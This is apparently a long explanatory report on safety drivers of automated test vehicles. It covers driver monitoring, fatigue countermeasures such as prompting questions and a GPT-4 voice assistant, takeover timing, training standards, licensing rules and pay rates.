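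The cameras and sensors that monitor drivers in private cars have a poor record. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published its first ratings of the safeguards in level 2 systems. It rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, the scientist who led the programme said that many cars did not adequately check whether the driver was watching the road or ready to take control, and that many gave reminders too late or too weakly.

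According to IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position to earn a good rating. The ratings assess the design of the safeguards, not how many hazards drivers miss while using them, so even a good score wouldn't show that cameras work for safety drivers. The low scores don't show that cameras are useless for them either, because an employer can install better equipment than most carmakers do.

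Drivers can also fool the monitoring equipment. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman describes how private motorists do it. Some attach a device to the steering wheel so that the car wrongly detects hands on it. Others wear sunglasses to hide their eyes, or hold a phone above the wheel so that they seem to be looking at the road. These tricks would be riskier for a driver at work, who could lose the job if a human rater spotted the phone.

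Koopman argues that monitoring should develop into "attention management". The car would help the driver stay attentive, drive more cautiously if that failed, and stop somewhere safe if the driver still did not respond. This makes sense for a test car, since nobody is supervising it if the safety driver falls asleep. But unless the car has a separate system for stopping, it would rely on the software that the driver was there to check.

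What drivers understand is harder to monitor than where they look, because a camera can't show it. On the Swedish test track, some drivers watched an obstacle until they hit it because they expected the car to avoid it. Trent Victor, who led those experiments, is also an author of Waymo's framework, which cites them as a reason to assess whether drivers understand the need to act. But the framework's cameras look for drowsiness and distraction, so a driver who was wide awake and wrongly confident in the car would pass every check.

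### Giving the driver something to do

Waymo's framework also includes small tasks, on the theory that people perform best with a moderate amount of stimulation. Specialists can start some of these themselves by commenting aloud on the car's driving, labelling what they see or rating a manoeuvre. If too much time or distance passes without any such activity, the car asks a question about current driving conditions, and the specialist answers by pressing a particular button on the wheel.

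The timing of the questions can vary so that experienced drivers do not learn when to expect them, and people who have answered slowly or wrongly can get more. A driver who misses a question gets another, and a second miss can lead to a call from support staff, live video monitoring or an invitation to take a break. If the driver seems seriously fatigued, the response can include pulling the car over.

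A question about the road is a better test than an instruction to press a button, which a driver could follow without looking up. Bainbridge objected to making operators write down instrument readings for the same reason. Still, a driver who correctly reports that it is raining may not have noticed a cyclist beside a parked van. Specialists may also ignore any question when the road needs their attention, so a missed question can mean that a driver is asleep or that they are doing the job well.

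Favaro and colleagues cite research in which such tasks improved drivers' performance and mental state, but they note that the benefits were short-lived. The car therefore prompts the driver repeatedly.

A conversation might hold a driver's interest better than a button. In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of conversation on 40 members of the public in a prototype level 3 car on an Australian test track. Participants watched videos during half an hour of more varied automated driving, then sat through seven identical three-minute laps with nothing to do. At the start of the sixth lap, a voice assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 talked to 25 of them for two minutes, while the other 15 had no conversation. The assistant asked, for example, what they could see around them or whether they had noticed any wildlife.

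Participants rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale before the drive, at the start of the fifth lap and at the start of the seventh. The average across both groups rose from 3.2 before the drive to 4.3 at the fifth lap. Sleepiness then fell among people who had talked to the assistant and kept rising among those who had not, and by the last rating the difference was statistically significant. Video showed that people looked around more and fidgeted less during the conversation, although some still yawned afterwards.

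The result is encouraging but is weak evidence about a full working day. The last rating came about a minute after the conversation ended, and participants gave it aloud to a safety driver sitting beside them, who knew whether they had talked to the assistant. The comparison group sat in silence, so any interruption might have worked as well. Mackworth's observers, for example, improved for a while after a telephone call. Most participants were also not very sleepy to begin with, as the average of 4.3 was well below 6, the threshold for suggesting a break in Waymo's framework.

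Cockram and colleagues did not report whether the conversation helped people take over, which matters more than how sleepy they felt. They cite an earlier simulator study in which drivers were 39% more likely to complete a takeover successfully when a voice assistant spoke every three minutes during a 30-minute drive. That assistant also gave hazard alerts, which may account for some of the improvement.

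Some people who were already alert considered the assistant a distraction. One participant reached for the steering wheel when it first spoke, apparently mistaking it for a request to take over. Others found it boring after two minutes, which is a bad sign for someone who would hear it every day. (Seeing Machines, a company that makes driver monitoring systems, helped pay for the research and employed two of its authors.)

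An employer could use such an assistant and still follow the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's rule that drivers should talk only about the safe operation of the vehicle, as long as the assistant talked only about the road. Several participants, however, wanted it to discuss other things.

### Alerts when control changes hands

A safety driver can switch the automation off by accident, for example by tapping the accelerator when the car hits a pothole. The car signals the change, but a drowsy driver may not notice, and then nobody is driving. Waymo's framework includes a second alert for this situation. The car checks its speed, how the driver took control and whether they have done anything since. If the takeover looks accidental or unnoticed, the car sounds the second alert. If the driver still does not respond, it can notify support staff. In an emergency the car can skip the second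 alert, because it might distract a driver who is already braking.

This measure addresses a narrow but serious danger, and it takes no staff time unless a driver fails to respond. It works because the car detects that control has changed, so the alarm does not sound when the software misses a pedestrian.

Researchers have also tried to make ordinary takeover requests more effective. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, combined a beep with the smell of peppermint. Their 18 participants each supervised a simulated car at 90 km/h for more than 20 minutes before receiving a takeover request because of a stationary vehicle ahead. The request was a beep alone, a beep with peppermint released at the same time, or a beep three seconds after the peppermint.

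| Reminder | Usable trials | Average takeover time | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beep alone | 12 | 3.8 s | 6 |
| Peppermint with the beep | 13 | 3.2 s | 7 |
| Peppermint 3 seconds earlier | 8 | 2.1 s | 3 |

Wang and colleagues do not rank the reminders. The early peppermint seems to have done best, but the experiment can't show that it helped. Equipment failures left only 33 of the 54 planned trials usable, and only 26 of those had takeover times. Each reminder was also used with a different version of the driving scenario, so differences between the scenarios could explain the results. The strongest reason for doubt is that participants remembered smelling the peppermint in only two of the eight trials in which the experimenter released it early.

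Drivers crashed in 16 of the 33 trials, although the car signalled them to take over every time. The scenario was deliberately demanding, but the crashes show that an alert can come too late to make up for 20 minutes of monotony.

### Breaks and shifts

Under Waymo's framework, specialists can take an extra break whenever they feel they need one. The company can also invite them to take one if a camera detects fatigue or they keep missing questions. If start times must change, they should move later, for instance by two hours a day, because people tend to sleep better that way. Employers can also give tired drivers work off the road, which lets them admit to fatigue without fear of retaliation.

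Favaro and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that interruptions to monotonous work help people stay alert. The Google trial fits this, since employees were careless far more often in long sessions than in short ones. But neither source gives a recommended length for a safety driver's stint.

Breaks probably do more for sleepiness than for the vigilance decrement, most of which occurs in the first 15 minutes of watching. Even if a break completely restored a driver's attention, a driver who then supervised for two hours, the consortium's baseline, would spend the last 105 minutes after most of the decline had happened. Avoiding the decline would require stints so short that drivers spent much of the day changing places.

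Drivers could instead alternate between supervising and driving. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment from the 1990s in which people monitored automation better after temporarily controlling the task themselves. In another experiment, people switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They performed better with the shorter cycles, but had to work harder and concentrated on one part of the task at the expense of others. In a later driving simulator study, people controlled the car better when it switched to manual on a fixed schedule than when it switched because they had looked away.

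A few minutes of manual driving every half hour would be easy to add to many test routes. However, the software would then drive fewer test miles, so the company would collect less data on its mistakes.

### A second person in the car

The consortium recommends putting two people in the car for early testing, but Waymo found this less reliable than it seems. According to Favaro and colleagues, the second specialist sits beside the driver and faces forward, so they can't see the driver's face clearly. They may also be busy with other work and miss subtle signs of fatigue.

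Colleagues can make each other less willing to admit they are tired. Specialists told Waymo that they took pride in not showing fatigue in front of a colleague and were reluctant to report someone they liked. They also tended to time their extra breaks around their colleague's needs instead of their own.

Some drivers stopped monitoring because they assumed their colleague would speak up if anything was wrong. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The colleague also gets bored, especially if their only task is to watch the driver, which may be even duller than watching the road.

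These findings come from Waymo's early investigations and discussions with staff, and Favaro and colleagues give no numbers. Waymo also saves money when one person can do the job. Its framework has new specialists start in pairs and work alone after an assessment, so the company evidently sees some value in a second person.

The objections are strongest against relying on a colleague to detect fatigue. A colleague can also watch the road, provide company and discourage rule-breaking, as two operators fired by Uber acknowledged. Cockram and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which having a co-driver delayed fatigue, as did a quiz about the drive.

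The benefit of a second observer depends on whether the two people miss the same things. Suppose a driver working alone misses 20 hazards in every 100. A colleague who watches just as well, and whose lapses are unrelated to the driver's, would spot 16 of those 20, so the pair would miss four. Now suppose the driver relaxes because someone else is there and misses 30, and the colleague spots only half of those. The pair then misses 15, which is fewer than the driver would miss alone but nearly four times as many as in the first case.

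The colleague also has to warn the driver, which uses up some of the little time there is to react.

Adding a second person takes by far the most staff time of any measure. The figures below are illustrative, except for the consortium's baseline for breaks.

| Measure | Extra staff time per hour of supervised driving |
|---|---|
| Questions and alerts from the car | Almost none |
| One-minute sleepiness survey every two hours | 0.5 minutes |
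| Remote rater who watches each driver for one minute in every 15 | 4 minutes |
| 15-minute break every two hours (consortium baseline) | 7.5 minutes |
| 15-minute break every hour | 15 minutes |
| Second person in the car | 60 minutes, plus their breaks |

On these figures, an employer could double the number of breaks and add remote checks for less than a fifth of the cost of a second person. A second person would still be worth the extra money in early testing, when the car makes frequent mistakes and someone has to record them. The cheaper option looks better for a mature system on a quiet road, where the main danger is drowsiness and a second person would have almost nothing to do.

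### Letting the human drive

All of these measures are meant to help people do a job they do badly. Researchers have suggested others too. In a 2019 survey, Cabrall and colleagues at Delft University of Technology sorted the recommendations of 34 papers on supervising automation into six kinds of solution. The examples in this table show what each kind might mean for a safety driver.

| Kind of solution | Example | Share of papers |
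|---|---|---|
| Help the person understand the system | Display what the car has detected | About 70% or more |
| Use the surroundings and the task | Ask about the junction ahead | About 70% or more |
| Supervise less | Shorter stints, or spells of manual driving | About half |
| Train, select or reward people | Practise responding to failures | About half |
| Change how the role feels | Keep the person steering, with automation as a backup | Under 20% |
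| Avoid the role | Test in simulation | Under 5% |

The shares are rough, because the three researchers who classified the papers all chose the same main category for only six of the 34. Only two papers were about cars, while many of the others concerned drones, aircraft or power plants. Even so, the gap is large, and in most of the papers, researchers took the supervisor's job as given and looked for ways to make it easier, as Waymo does in its framework.

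One small change to the supervisor's role is to let drivers steer without switching the automation off. In an IIHS study, drivers were more likely to stay alert in cars that allowed this, according to The Verge Today (2024). Chu and colleagues interviewed drivers who said that steering often switches the automation off in test cars, so even a small correction means taking over completely.

In a more radical design, the person drives and the automation takes over only when they stop paying attention. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 91 students, who each used a desktop driving simulator for less than three minutes while doing a distracting memory task on a laptop. Some supervised an automated car, some drove with a backup that could take control when an eye tracker showed them looking away, and some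 drove without automation. Each met a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle, neither of which the automation could detect.

Supervisors failed to respond in 16 of 52 encounters (31%). With the backup, the experimenters counted only three cases out of 102 where the driver did not notice the hazard or did not try to avoid it. Drivers with the backup also spent much less time looking away than supervisors (54% compared with 75%), and about as much as people driving without automation.

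The comparison makes the backup look better than it is. The researchers examined steering and braking records for supervisors, but relied on the experimenter's notes for drivers with the backup. In five further collisions, nobody could tell whether the driver had noticed the hazard, so the true figure could be as high as eight in 102, which is still far below 31%.

Of the 102 encounters with the backup, 45 ended in a collision, while nobody driving without automation hit anything. Cabrall and colleagues attributed 37 of these collisions to problems with the experiment. Software faults accounted for 18. In the other 19, drivers saw the hazard and tried to avoid it but could not regain control from the automation. That is partly a fault of this simulator, but any car that takes control from its driver must also return it at the right time.

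The backup worked better when it monitored the road as well as the driver's eyes. One version took over whenever the driver looked away for too long, and it controlled the car 56% of the time. Another took over only if the car was also heading off the road or towards something the system could detect, which reduced this to 17% without a significant increase in the time spent off the road. Drivers were also more satisfied with this second version.

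A design in which the human drives could suit private motorists, but it can't replace most road testing, because a company has to let its software drive to find out how well it drives. The software could instead run in the background while a person drives and record what it would have done. Engineers could then compare its choices with the driver's, but they would not see how other road users react to a car driven by software.

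A company can back up the safety driver with an emergency braking system that works independently of the software under test. Such a system could brake for some hazards that both the software and the driver miss, as Volvo's probably would have in Tempe. It would require no staff time, but the simulator experiment on emergency braking suggests that drivers watch the road less carefully when their brakes intervene readily.

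## What skills does the job require?

Safety drivers disagree about how much skill their job takes. "As long as you can drive, you can be a safety driver," one of the Chinese interviewees told Chu and colleagues. Another said he had to pass three strict exams and that about half his group failed.

Unlike an ordinary motorist, a safety driver must predict what the software will do, spot its errors early, recover the vehicle from a position the driver did not choose, and report what happened in terms that engineers can use. Standards may differ between employers.

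### Beyond ordinary driving

Unlike an ordinary motorist, a safety driver approaching a parked van has to judge whether the car will slow down, based on its past behaviour and what its sensors can detect. One interviewee needed about a year to get to know his car. Employers can teach part of this skill in a classroom. *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation?* (Martelaro, Fox and colleagues, 2022) notes that rain and snow limit lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and that some light conditions stop cameras from seeing. A driver who knows this can anticipate problems on a wet evening before the car does anything unusual.

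A safety driver has to keep comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing. The earliest sign of an error is often that the car fails to act, for example by holding its speed where a careful driver would already have slowed down. A driver who waits for the car to do something alarming will notice the error too late.

Recovery is harder than normal driving because the car may already be going too fast or be too close to something. Other traffic also complicates it. Interviewees told Chu and colleagues that their cars were so cautious and stopped so readily that vehicles behind might hit them. One said that some novices sometimes failed to notice what was around them, which made them prone to accidents.

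Drivers also need usable controls to apply their skills. Martelaro and colleagues describe a shuttle attendant in Las Vegas who had driven full-size buses for three years and trained with the shuttle's manufacturer. In 2017 the shuttle stopped for a truck reversing towards it. The attendant pressed the emergency button but did not have time to switch to manual mode and move the shuttle away, and the truck hit it. The company running the service said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies.

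A good safety driver needs to know what the car does well, as well as where it fails, because intervening is sometimes a mistake. At the Tokyo Games in 2021, an automated shuttle struck a blind Paralympic athlete after its operator overrode the system, wrongly assuming that the athlete could see the shuttle and would not cross. Of the 26 Chinese drivers, 21 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right. That preference is reasonable for people who cannot see what the car is planning and have no time to find out.

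The least obvious skill is reporting the car's behaviour in detail. An engineer can learn little from "It braked late". It is more useful to report that the car began to slow only after passing a van's rear bumper, in light rain, with the sun low ahead. According to the NTSB, Uber's operators marked errors and near misses on a tablet and discussed their shift with a supervisor for 10 to 15 minutes afterwards.

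Drivers can also be reluctant to report problems. One interviewee kept his guesses about faults to himself until he was certain, because he was not an engineer. Another was afraid to ask his manager about simple problems in case he looked incompetent. Most knew more about the sensors than about the software, and one said that he checked the radar and cameras first if the car stalled. An employer that wants good reports therefore has to teach drivers something about the software and make them feel safe reporting guesses that may be wrong. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends training everyone in the vehicle to document their concerns and encouraging them to share those concerns openly.

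### When to take over

Chinese companies gave their drivers opposite instructions about when to intervene. Some wanted drivers to delay taking over so that engineers could see the car's error, while one manager said that "if you feel something wrong, you must take-over promptly". Chu and colleagues found that companies tended to ask for later takeovers when they cared most about efficient testing and good data, and for earlier ones when they cared most about safety.

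Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and the driver must decide how long to wait before braking. If the software has detected the obstacle, the car should brake gently, at 2 m/s². If the car passes the point where gentle braking should begin without braking, the driver has some evidence of a fault. The driver then needs one second to react and brakes at 5 m/s², as in the earlier stopping-distance example. The driver can therefore watch what the car does only between that point and the last point at which there is still room to react and stop.

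| Speed | Distance at which the car should start braking | Distance at which the driver must decide to brake | Time available to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 11 m | 11 m | None |
| 25 mph | 31 m | 24 m | 0.7 s |
| 35 mph | 61 m | 40 m | 1.3 s |
| 45 mph | 101 m | 61 m | 2.0 s |

At city speeds, a driver who waits to see whether the car will brake has well under a second in which waiting is both safe and informative, and spends part of it noticing that the car has not slowed. The driver has more time on a faster road with a clear view, but none if a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph. Waiting is much easier to defend when the car's error can't hurt anyone, for example when it is slow to proceed at an empty junction.

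Engineers can also learn some of what a car would have done if the driver had not taken over early. Google simulated this for its test cars, and a company can restage the situation on a closed course. Neither is a perfect substitute for the real event, since a simulation depends on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. But both weaken the case for asking a driver to let a dangerous error unfold on a public road.

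A more skilled driver can partly avoid the conflict. Someone who knows the car well has greater sensitivity, in the sense used earlier for vigilance, and can leave harmless oddities alone while acting early on dangerous errors.

### Who gets the job, and how they learn it

The Chinese companies looked for long driving experience, quick reactions and good driving habits. Of the 26 people Chu and colleagues interviewed, 16 had driven for ride-hailing or similar platforms, eight had driven taxis and three had driven trucks; some had done more than one of these jobs. They averaged 6.8 years of professional driving, including their time as safety drivers.

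Before the Tempe crash, Uber did not ask its safety drivers for professional driving experience. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the crash, had worked mainly in online moderation, though she had also driven part-time for Uber's ride service. More driving experience probably would not have stopped her from streaming a show while on duty.

Interviewees also said that companies preferred younger drivers, supposedly because they react faster, learn the technology more easily and can concentrate all day. Chu and colleagues found no solid evidence that younger people supervise better, and cited studies in which young and middle-aged people did not differ significantly in how they took over control of the vehicle.

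Training in China lasted from a few weeks to several months, depending on the company. Recruits studied the basics of the technology, the rules of conduct and what to do after an accident. They then supervised a car alongside a coach or senior driver, starting on a simple proving ground and moving on to busy city streets. Those who failed the tests had to retrain or leave. One man recalled that about half of one group failed, which shows that some companies were selective but is too little evidence to judge the whole industry.

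Many drivers said that the theory did little to help them judge what the car could do, and that they learned more from mistakes. "After being startled, you can remember this lesson very well," said the man whose company had warned him that radar often misses low objects. This is a believable account of how people learn, but it is worrying because drivers' mistakes also put other road users at risk.

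A company can teach the same kind of lesson on a closed course through fault injection, in which an instructor deliberately makes the system fail. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends this but says companies should never do it on public roads. It also suggests using simulators for situations that could injure someone.

Teaching drivers about particular hazards is not enough if they aren't watching the road. Uber's three-week course covered jaywalkers, which its software could not handle, as well as cyclists, animals and aggressive motorists. After the crash, Uber required 30 hours of training and evaluation before operators could drive a test car on the road, even manually, and further training before they could supervise the car driving itself. The NTSB reports that the new course covered emergency manoeuvres, fatigue and distraction.

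### Every update makes some knowledge out of date

A safety driver's knowledge of the car applies to one version of the software. An update may fix a fault at one junction and create another somewhere else, and the driver can't see which of the car's behaviours have changed. Drivers told Chu and colleagues that after each change to the software or hardware they had to form a new understanding of how the car behaved, with no official way to check whether it was right. Companies paid less attention to drivers' understanding once the drivers were no longer novices.

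A fault that never gets fixed can even be easier to handle. One driver complained that his car went wrong at the same junction for a long time, although he and his colleagues had reported it repeatedly. He felt ignored, but he knew where to expect the fault.

Drivers need a surprisingly long time to learn that a new version is reliable. A car that fails at a junction on one pass in four still has about a 6% chance of getting through ten times in a row without a mistake. Even after 73 faultless passes, as many as Vasquez's automated laps of her route, a driver could not confidently rule out a failure rate of 4%. After an update that affects the car's behaviour at that junction, the driver has to start counting again.

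SAE International (2020) recommends that a manager explain to safety drivers any software update that affects how the vehicle performs, and that a qualified person assess the risk before anyone adjusts the software during a road test. The consortium recommends periodic written tests on the current version and pre-shift briefings. Uber already gave its operators daily briefings on new software before the Tempe crash.

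Briefings can cover only the changes that engineers know about. Engineers can warn a driver that the new software version brakes later for cyclists if they intended that change or found it in testing. Part of the driver's job is to find changes that nobody intended.

### What guidance and law ask for

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium gives the most detailed account of how to prepare a safety driver. It asks for at least three years' driving experience, no serious traffic violations in the past three years, a drug test and a criminal background check. It also advises interviewers to look for people who are interested in technology but "not naively confident" in it, and who expect the system to fail. Training then proceeds in stages.

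| Stage | What the trainee does | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Basic driving | Practises vehicle control, evasive manoeuvres and defensive driving, then drives manually in conditions like those of the test area | Written exam and driving test |
| Learning the system | Studies the sensors and their limits, then meets scripted hazards and deliberate faults on a closed course | Written test and closed-course assessment |
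| Public roads | Rides along or acts as co-driver, then supervises the car with experienced staff | Staff verify skills in increasingly complex traffic |
| On the job | Attends refresher courses and practises rarely used skills | Periodic retesting |

In December 2020 SAE International added the consortium's advice to J3018, its guidance on road testing, and upgraded the document from an information report to a recommended practice. SAE also advises companies to pair novices with experienced testers. In 2021 the British Standards Institution published Britain's counterpart, PAS 1884, a guide to safety operators in automated vehicle trials. Favaro and colleagues complained in 2022 that both documents mentioned fatigue only briefly, in passages on driver monitoring.

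Until recently, there was no standard certificate for drivers who had completed such training. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), issued in July, sets out an exam with an approved examiner. Drivers who pass receive an endorsement to the general driving certificate that SAE International's *Driving Level Skill Certification* (2025) established. Other endorsements cover winter driving and towing. Employers can use the test driver endorsement when hiring, but it can't certify that a driver knows a particular company's latest software.

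The California Code of Regulations' *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program*, as worded in March 2024, required manufacturers to run a training programme and send the state an outline of it. The course had to cover the technology under test and defensive driving, including practice in recovering from hazardous situations. These rules let each manufacturer decide most of what its drivers learned.

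California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers must begin testing with a safety driver and complete 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, before testing without a driver. The rules also set licensing and training requirements for people who drive or assist vehicles remotely.

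In China, national road-testing rules that three ministries issued in 2021 required safety drivers to have at least three years' driving experience and to be able to handle an emergency. The employer had to train them in automated driving. Like California, China put most of the responsibility for training on the company.

### What a commercial licence adds

Uber's test car had a rated weight of 6,635 pounds, so its operator needed only an ordinary licence. In the United States, drivers of heavy trucks, generally those rated at 26,001 pounds or more, need a commercial licence. Applicants must show that they can inspect the truck, reverse and position it, and drive it in traffic. They also undergo medical checks and drug tests. California's new rules extend the existing state and federal requirements for commercial vehicles to automated trucks.

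The truck licence matters most when the safety driver has to correct a fault. A sudden swerve that would avoid a crash in a car can roll a truck over, and hard braking on a slippery road can make the trailer swing round. A truck also needs more room to stop than a car. A safety driver without experience of trucks could notice a fault in time and still cause a crash by reacting as they would in a car.

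A truck licence tests driving but not the skills needed to supervise an automated truck, such as predicting what the software will do and recognising and reporting its errors. A truck driver who moves into this work needs the same training in the automated system as a former taxi driver. Favaro and colleagues note that Waymo also applied much of its fatigue programme to its trucks, where separate federal rules for commercial drivers apply as well.

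### Do skills fade without practice?

Airlines have the longest experience of this problem, because pilots spend much of each flight supervising an autopilot. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

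Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that manual flying skills can fade too. They asked 126 airline pilots to fly a precise landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice mattered more than total flying experience. The studies are compatible, since a pilot can be less precise and still control the aircraft adequately.

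Safety drivers probably keep their ordinary driving skills better than long-haul pilots keep their landing skills. Vasquez had operated Uber's cars for 234 hours, and the NTSB counted 152 of them in automated mode, leaving 82 hours, or about a third, of manual driving. Most safety drivers presumably also drive outside work.

None of this gives them practice at swerving around an obstacle or correcting a car that has begun to drift. The consortium recommends closed-course refreshers for these rarely used skills but does not say how often to hold them. If safety drivers are like the pilots, their judgement is more at risk than their steering, and they will keep that judgement better if they follow every decision the car makes.

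Drivers can also lose readiness within a single drive. Martelaro and colleagues cite research in which people reacted more slowly the longer they had been disengaged from driving, whether or not they had something else to think about. This loss is temporary, so a few minutes of manual driving might remedy it, but an annual refresher course would not.

### Does a better car need a less skilled driver?

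SAE International's guidance distinguishes between early and late prototypes. Gardnerweb's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers* explains that drivers of early prototypes have to intervene more often, so they should train in emergency handling and evasive driving. Drivers of more advanced prototypes need different skills. According to Favaro and colleagues, the guidance suggests that they may not need as much specialised training.

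An early prototype may brake violently or veer towards the kerb several times a day, so its driver must be good at correcting these errors. If a mature car almost never makes such errors, a company might reasonably reserve its best drivers for the prototypes.

Favaro and colleagues accept that the advice may be right about a system's technical limitations, but warn against applying it to fatigue and complacency. The driver of a late prototype has less to do, which makes it harder to stay attentive. Under Waymo's own framework, a mature system is not a reason to skip training, and specialists may work alone only with certain software releases.

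Drivers of late prototypes also have fewer chances to learn. In the earlier invented example, the driver of the most reliable car takes over once in 400 hours, or about five times in a working year. The Chinese drivers said they learned mainly from being startled, and five surprises a year teach a driver little. An afternoon of fault injection with 20 failures would give that driver as much practice as four years on the road.

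The remaining failures are also likely to be more unusual, because engineers fix the common ones first. As the automation matures, the driver therefore has to recognise errors that nobody has listed. The driver still needs emergency handling skills, because a rare failure can require as hard a swerve as a common one.

Nobody appears to have tested whether extra training makes safety drivers better at catching a mature system's mistakes. The nearest evidence is from the Swedish test-track experiments, and their results are discouraging for short courses. More than a quarter of the people who had half an hour of training still hit the obstacle. They had only watched a video of somebody else dealing with such a failure, and had not practised dealing with one themselves, as they would in fault-injection training.

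## What are safety drivers paid, and on what terms?

In spring 2026, agencies hiring safety drivers for cars in the United States mostly offered $20 to $30 an hour. That is more than a typical employed taxi driver earns and close to the median wage for all American jobs. Companies developing automated trucks paid more, usually $31 to $43 an hour.

Official wage statistics have no separate category for safety drivers, so these figures come from job advertisements and a recruitment site's estimates. The advertised rate may differ from what the employer pays, and several advertisements can describe the same job.

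### Advertised pay and official wages

Trucking People's *LOCAL Self-Driving Car Operator (No CDL Required)* (2026) offered $20 to $25 an hour for a morning shift in Austin and $24 to $28 for one ending at 11 pm. JobSpider's *Self-Driving Car Operator Job* (2026), posted a day later, offered $25 in the same city. It links to Trucking People's application page, so both ads may well be for the same vacancies. Royalty Hospitality Staffing's *Safety Drivers* (2026) also offered $25 in Dallas. Wealth Recruitment's *Overnight* (2026) offered the highest rate for a car, $29 for overnight work in San Francisco.

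ZipRecruiter's *Autonomous Vehicle Operator Jobs* (2026) put average pay at $23.91 an hour on 8 June, with most people earning between $20.91 and $26.20. These figures are estimates rather than wage survey results, and they depend heavily on the job title. Four days later, ZipRecruiter (2026) gave an average of $50.32 an hour for "autonomous vehicle testing", presumably because that title also covers engineers.

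Official wage figures are much more reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) uses a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces, two-thirds of which responded. The official figures in the table below are medians for May 2025. Those for taxi, shuttle and truck drivers are annual pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs*, divided by 2,080 hours to give an hourly rate. The figure for bus drivers comes from O*NET's *National Wages 53-3052.00*.

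| Job | Hourly pay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle driver or chauffeur | $17.93 | Official median |
| Taxi driver | $20.24 | Official median |
| Safety driver in a car | $23.91 | ZipRecruiter estimate |
| All occupations | $24.51 | Official median |
| Heavy-truck driver | $28.19 | Official median |
| Transit or intercity bus driver | $28.39 | Official median |
| Safety driver in a truck | $31 to $43 | Advertised rates |

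The pay figures for safety drivers are about a year newer than the official figures, which makes safety drivers' pay look slightly better than it is. Median pay for all jobs rose by 3% in the year to May 2025.

A bigger weakness of the comparison with taxi drivers is that the official wage data leave out the self-employed, who make up about 86% of taxi and ride-hailing drivers. These drivers usually pay for their own fuel and repairs, while a safety driver uses the company's car. The official median therefore doesn't show what ride-hailing drivers keep after costs, which someone thinking of leaving Uber for a job at $25 an hour would want to know.

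The truck companies' rates are high even for experienced truck drivers. Aurora (2026) offered $31 to $38.50 an hour, and Waabi's *Vehicle Operator (CDL)* offers $31 to $43 plus shares and an annual bonus. Kodiak's *Class A Safety Driver* offers $37, or about $77,000 a year full-time. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, only a tenth of truck drivers earned more than $78,800 in May 2024. All three companies want at least three years' experience with heavy trucks, so part of the gap between their rates and the median for truck drivers reflects experience.

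Figures from outside the United States are scarcer. In Sixth Tone's *On the Go*, Li Cheng, who supervises robotaxis for Baidu in Wuhan, says he earns about as much as he did working for a ride-hailing service, where he made 200 to 300 yuan (roughly $30 to $40) after fuel for a day of eight to 12 hours. That is one man's account, given while he still worked for Baidu. In Dubai, WeRide's *Safety Officer (Contract)* offers 3,000 to 5,000 dirhams (about $820 to $1,360) a month for up to eight hours of test driving a day.

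### Agencies, contracts and shifts

Many safety drivers do not work directly for the company whose software they supervise. One Dallas job listed by ZipRecruiter, at $24 to $26 an hour, involves Uber, the staffing firm HireArt, and Avride, which develops the robotaxis. Royalty's advertisement is probably for the same job, since it gives an equivalent salary range, mentions HireArt, and requires any Uber driver account an applicant holds to be in good standing. If so, Royalty is a fourth company involved, as the recruiter.

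Contracts are short. Trucking People offered a year in Austin, Royalty offered a year in Dallas, and Aurora offered six months with a possible extension. ZipRecruiter classes 67% of openings as full-time and 33% as contract work, but that probably understates how common contracts are, because a job can be both. Royalty's contract, for instance, guarantees full-time hours for a fixed term, and ResumeGeni's *Safety Driver* (2026) has "Full Time/Contract" in its title.

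Some contract drivers in this field are employees with benefits rather than gig workers. Royalty's drivers are employees for tax purposes and get subsidised health insurance, a retirement plan, and employer-paid disability and life insurance. Trucking People promises much the same. Kodiak pays 90% of its drivers' health insurance premiums, and Tesla, which employs its *AI Safety Operator* in Chicago directly, provides benefits from the first day.

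A safety driver can be prosecuted after a crash, but the agencies in Austin, Dallas and San Francisco do not mention any help with legal costs. Tesla lists "theft & legal services" among its optional benefits but does not say whether these would cover a crash at work.

Shifts are long compared with the time people can reliably watch a road. Royalty's drivers work four 10.5-hour shifts a week. Waabi's normal day is 10 hours, but its drivers must accept shifts of up to about 14 hours. Drivers supervise for only part of that time. Wealth Recruitment specifies four to eight hours of driving per shift, and Tesla six to eight.

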